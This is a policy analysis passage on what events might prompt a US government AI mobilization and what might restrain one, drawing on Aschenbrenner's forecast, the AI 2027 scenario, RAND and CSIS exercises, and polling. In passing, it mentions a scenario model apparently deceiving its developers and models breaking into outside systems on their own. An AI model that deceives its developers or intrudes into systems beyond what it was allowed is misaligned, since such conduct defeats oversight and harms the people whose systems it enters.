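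The determinations don't require companies to do anything, as the legal publisher Mondaq explains. The trade magazine ENR noted that they named no projects, sums or dates, whereas President Biden had put $250 million behind an earlier effort to make more heat pumps. Biden had also issued a determination on transformers in June 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. Trump issued another four years later because transformers were still scarce.

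Land and permits may be a cheaper way to help. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that suitable sites and access to power have become as important to the expansion of AI as better models and chips. Federal land would give developers sites, and faster approval of power lines would let them use chips sooner. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data center in just over four months, while 16 months is considered fast for a similar project, so there is room to speed up construction. But the shortage of chips would soon limit how much faster construction could help.

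A mobilization would be harder to keep secret than it was in the 1940s. The government could stop companies from publishing their training methods and limit who could use the results, but it could not hide the data centers. Epoch AI uses satellite images and public permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. It has estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one. Chinese analysts can presumably make similar estimates of American sites, and would probably notice a mobilization while its first data centers were still under construction.

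## What kind of AI event could set off a mobilization?

In the best-known forecast of an AI mobilization, *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the U.S. government would take charge of the country's most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. He expected Congress to approve trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading companies to merge into a national effort he called "The Project". His forecast doesn't depend on a single shock, but others have looked for one event that could have a similar effect, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

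### A government project by 2028?

Aschenbrenner noted that each year companies were using about three times as much computing power to train their largest models, and better algorithms were making that power about three times as useful. Together with the gains he expected from letting models use tools and work for longer, these trends implied the equivalent, by the end of 2027, of 100,000 times the computing power OpenAI had used for GPT-4. He thought models might then be able to do the work of AI researchers, and could speed up AI research so much that systems far more intelligent than people would follow within a few years. He thought the government would never leave such systems to startups, because a lead of a few months in developing them might decide a war.

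He expected Washington to react late, as it had to Covid-19 and the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and a full-scale effort began only in December 1941. He thought a consensus on AI would form gradually among scientists and officials, helped by frightening demonstrations, such as a model breaking into critical systems on its own, and by the discovery of Chinese spies in American AI companies.

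The atomic bomb project and the pandemic response are both weaker precedents than they look. Full-scale work on the bomb began in the same month as the attack on Pearl Harbor, and most of the money Congress approved during the pandemic replaced lost income.

His premises also don't make a government project inevitable. Electricity spread quickly and became essential to every modern army, yet private companies built most of the American industry and the government remained a customer. The armed forces usually keep the last stages of a weapon's design secret and buy the steel and electronics on the open market. They could do the same with AI if a model becomes a weapon only after someone adds secret data and tools. The atomic bomb was an exception because governments could control the uranium and plutonium it required. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) points out that anyone who steals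 a model's weights, by contrast, can copy them without limit.

Aschenbrenner could reply that easy copying gives the government more reason to guard the weights, and that only a few huge data centers can train the best models. The events of June 2026 partly support him, because officials judged a general-purpose model dangerous as it stood. But they responded with an export order and let the company put the model back on sale within three weeks.

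Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to May 21, 2026, and found that most technical ones had held up. For example, Aschenbrenner expected models to master a test of graduate-level science within a generation or two, and the best score rose from about 60 percent to 94 percent. The political forecasts were much less accurate. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the administration had loosened export controls that Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten.

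Since then the government has begun to influence which models companies release, which is a little closer to his forecast. Models have also broken into outside systems, much as he predicted, but no agency took over a company as a result. The forecast has two years left. Its more basic problem is that private investors are already putting close to a trillion dollars a year into AI, so the companies need Congress's money less than he assumed.

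#### A proposal that is already written

Congress has had a proposal for a national program since November 2024, two months before the alarm over DeepSeek's R1. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, voted for the report. They wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give the program a DX rating, the highest priority for defense orders. Like NSC-68, the recommendation included no cost estimate.

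Two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the report the following February with Axios (2025), which described a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China. But Congress did not fund the program, either then or after Kimi K3. Schriver and Kuiken now lead the commission, which published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on November 18. The AI proposals that Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) highlights from that report are controls. One would require independent security reviews before anyone used Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure. Another would require exporters to show that selling advanced chips to China would not leave American buyers short of them.

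#### A takeover without an appropriation

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal a model from the leading American company in early 2027, and the White House responds by tightening security there. Months later, someone leaks a memo warning that the company's newest model may be deceiving its developers, and public alarm leads the government to help supervise the company. In one of two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to give the company most of its leading rivals' computing power.

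The story describes a mobilization that would barely appear in the federal budget, because the government would take control of chips that companies had already bought. Since it is only a story, it isn't evidence that any of this is likely.

### How China could pull ahead

Huw Roberts, writing for RUSI, defined a genuine Sputnik moment as one in which China surpasses the United States, and described two ways it could happen. The first is through practical use. Chinese companies have concentrated on cheap models and on putting AI into factories, cities and ordinary businesses. If that made China's economy much more productive, Americans might slowly realize they had spent too much on ever larger models and too little on using them.

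Such a realization would not happen on a particular date, so it would probably not cause a threat shock. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives an example of how slowly Washington can respond. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American phone networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to spend billions of dollars removing it. The Homeland Security Committee fears that the same thing is happening with Chinese AI models.

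Roberts's other route would be more sudden. Chinese scientists, with government support, are exploring alternatives to today's large models, including AI modeled more closely on the brain. A success could surprise American companies that had invested almost entirely in scale, and make their data centers less of an advantage. The best early response might then be to hire scientists and fund laboratories, at a small fraction of the cost of Apollo.

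Roberts sets a higher bar than the historical record supports. Sputnik caused alarm even though the Soviet Union had little real lead, so a convincing sign that a rival is ahead is enough.

### Four possible events

| Event | How visible? | What could money buy? | Closest precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rival's clearly superior model | Obvious if released, hard to confirm if secret | Chips and power, which companies are already buying | Sputnik |
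| A new weapon or code-breaking ability | Possibly hidden for years | Safer codes, defenses or a matching weapon | Soviet atomic test |
| A damaging attack carried out with AI | Damage obvious, attacker perhaps not | Repairs, security, vaccines | September 11 |
| A war over Taiwan | Unmistakable | Ships, missiles and chip factories | Invasion of South Korea |

#### A superior model

If a Chinese company released a model that clearly beat every American one, testers would confirm it within days. If the model were open-weight, Americans could also run it themselves, which would make the lead less frightening. A secret lead would alarm Americans more, but it would be harder to prove.

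*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise about responding to a secret program, held at RAND, a research organization that often works for the Pentagon. Participants advised the president after intelligence reports that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that an American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted government support. Participants spent much of the discussion on whether the technical claims were true. They often favored capital investment, looser energy rules and giving companies access to classified data.

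They disagreed about the goal. Those more worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold China back, while those more worried about AI itself were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

The imagined Chinese program would cost about 0.6 percent of American GDP, roughly the same share as the yearly response to Sputnik. But that is less than a quarter of what American firms now invest each year in data centers and related equipment, so Congress might reasonably ask what a matching American program would add.

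#### A weapon or broken codes

Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). His example was an AI so good at finding flaws in an enemy's cyberdefenses that a first strike would leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind.

A country with that ability would have good reason to hide it, because a victim who learned of it could repair the flaws. The same is true of breaking codes. Americans might therefore learn of a Chinese success only through a spy or a leak. They are more likely to become alarmed when American companies find a weakness first, as happened in late 2026, and officials realize that China could find it too.

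Money could fix the problem of broken codes, but the fix might not be very expensive. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems to codes that resist quantum computers would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years, excluding national security systems. Private companies would have to replace far more, and AI might find flaws in the new codes too. Even if the federal cost were ten times as high, it would be only about 0.02 percent of GDP a year.

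If AI helped China build much better missiles or drones, Congress could spend more on defenses and matching weapons through the ordinary defense budget. But a single weapons test might change the overall budget as little as the Soviet atomic test and China's 2021 hypersonic test did.

#### An attack carried out with AI

*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that cyberattacks have so far done limited damage mainly because skilled attackers are scarce, a shortage that AI can relieve.

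CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on July 21, 2026, in which members of two House committees played against an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The exercise was set in an imagined crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, from ports and railroads to the AI systems that manage shipments, and won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than the other side.

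The members spread their defenses widely, but the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then attacked the software connecting shippers and terminals, and finally the data used to schedule cargo. It aimed to delay American forces and create doubt about what was happening. The article recommended modest steps, including more exercises of this kind, a lasting law on sharing warnings, and cybersecurity grants for states.

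The response to a real attack would depend heavily on who was responsible. A criminal group using a downloaded model would have no fleet or arms industry to outbuild, so the response might resemble the one after September 11. If investigators traced the attack to China and concluded that China was preparing for war, Americans would have new evidence of a rival's intentions, as they did in June 1950. But China could deny responsibility, and public alarm could fade during a slow or disputed investigation.

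RAND has also tested responses to other disasters. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of an exercise about a damaging AI cyberattack, in which participants stressed resilience and advance planning. In ten more exercises, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) asked 119 officials and experts how to respond to a pandemic started by an accidentally released virus that had been designed with AI. The government could respond to such a pandemic with another vaccine program, but the last one cost only about 0.08 percent of GDP.

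#### War over Taiwan

A Chinese invasion of Taiwan is the most likely of the four events to raise the defense budget as a whole. It would be an attack by a rival with large forces, and Congress could respond by funding ships, missiles and aircraft. It would also threaten the supply of most of the world's advanced chips. Aschenbrenner compares having their production in Taiwan to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960.

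The same shortage would make an AI program much harder to expand. New factories would take years to replace Taiwan's output, so at first the government could only decide who used the chips already in the country. It might pool them for military work or ration them among hospitals, banks and the armed forces.

A large American mobilization is still not certain. The United States didn't fight in Ukraine as it had in Korea, and its defense spending hardly changed as a share of GDP after Russia invaded. If China blockaded Taiwan without firing on anyone, or if the president chose not to intervene, the American response might be closer to the one for Ukraine than the one for Korea.

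### What could turn alarm into restraint

#### Fear of the technology

A frightening AI event could lead people to demand less AI. After the warnings of September 2026, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders wanted a slowdown. The following month, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs. The government could therefore take over AI companies to restrain them rather than to race China.

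But fear can also lead to a race. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb over the objections of leading scientists once he heard that the Russians could build one too. A president who believes China will develop a dangerous AI whatever the United States does may make the same decision.

#### Sabotage by a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that an American crash program to beat China in AI would provoke China. China could not safely wait while the United States built an AI that might give Americans permanent military dominance. It could first spy on the program, then secretly corrupt its software or training, and attack its data centers as a last resort. The United States could do the same to a Chinese program. The paper argues that this threat could deter both countries from trying to build such an AI, much as the threat of nuclear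 retaliation deters a first strike.

Aschenbrenner also expects each side to have a strong incentive to disable the other's data centers, but he concludes that the government should build data centers and guard them. The history of the atomic bomb gives him some support, since the United States did not attack the Soviet program in its early years and the Soviets went on to build thousands of nuclear weapons.

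The risk of sabotage is also a poor argument against a government program in particular, because private companies are already building data centers in plain view, and China would have as much reason to fear a superior AI owned by a company. A secret Pentagon program might look more threatening, but it is unclear how China would know that either kind of project was close to success. An open attack on an American data center could backfire, because it is the kind of event that has led to mobilization before. Secret interference would be safer for the attacker, but companies might mistake it for an ordinary fault and try again.

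#### Agreements with China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, BigGo Finance reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans to always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

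These are limited commitments. The United States tightened limits on chip sales to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the leaders remained far apart on international rules. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip limits and an unfinished tariff deal could strain relations again.

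A communication channel with China would be most useful in the hours after an attack of uncertain origin, when China could use it to deny responsibility or help find the attacker. But failed talks can increase alarm, as the collapse of the Paris summit did in 1960.

#### The wrong analogy

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misguiding policy. The comparison is common in government, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons accepts that the comparison usefully draws attention to how much power a few people hold, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide to release a powerful model.

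Unlike a nuclear weapon, which kills when a leader uses it, an AI model released to the public does harm later, through what very large numbers of users do with it. A program that aimed only to reach a new level of AI before China would not reduce that danger, and might leave officials less time to deal with it.

The analogy fits better in one respect, because training the best models takes huge data centers, which governments can find and control more easily than software. Even a poor analogy can persuade Congress, much as the false claim of a missile gap helped Kennedy win an election.

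### Would the public support it?

Americans say they want to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that in a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at least 6 out of 10, and 37 percent rated it 10. But only 15 percent were confident that the country would have the most advanced AI in a decade, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025).

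Public support for more spending is less clear. An I&I/TIPP poll published two weeks after the DeepSeek alarm found that a majority feared losing the lead to China and that Americans backed more government investment, according to The Daily BS's *A 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025). But in a poll by the research firm Public First, more Americans called extra government funding for AI research a bad idea than a good one. The only other policies that did as badly were a tax on using AI and a ban on new AI research. The alarm may have raised support for spending, but mentioning China may also have affected the answers.

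Support for caution is much stronger. In a Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans preferred keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Even among Republicans, 79 percent preferred the rules. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development.

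People can support both investing more in military AI and cooperating with China. In a 2018 survey experiment, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to read an argument for staying ahead of China, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or no argument. They then asked about each policy separately. The arguments did little to change people's answers, and many people agreed with both policies.

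But a few sentences in a survey are a poor substitute for a real attack. Public opinion may also matter less than officials' beliefs about it, as it did after Sputnik.
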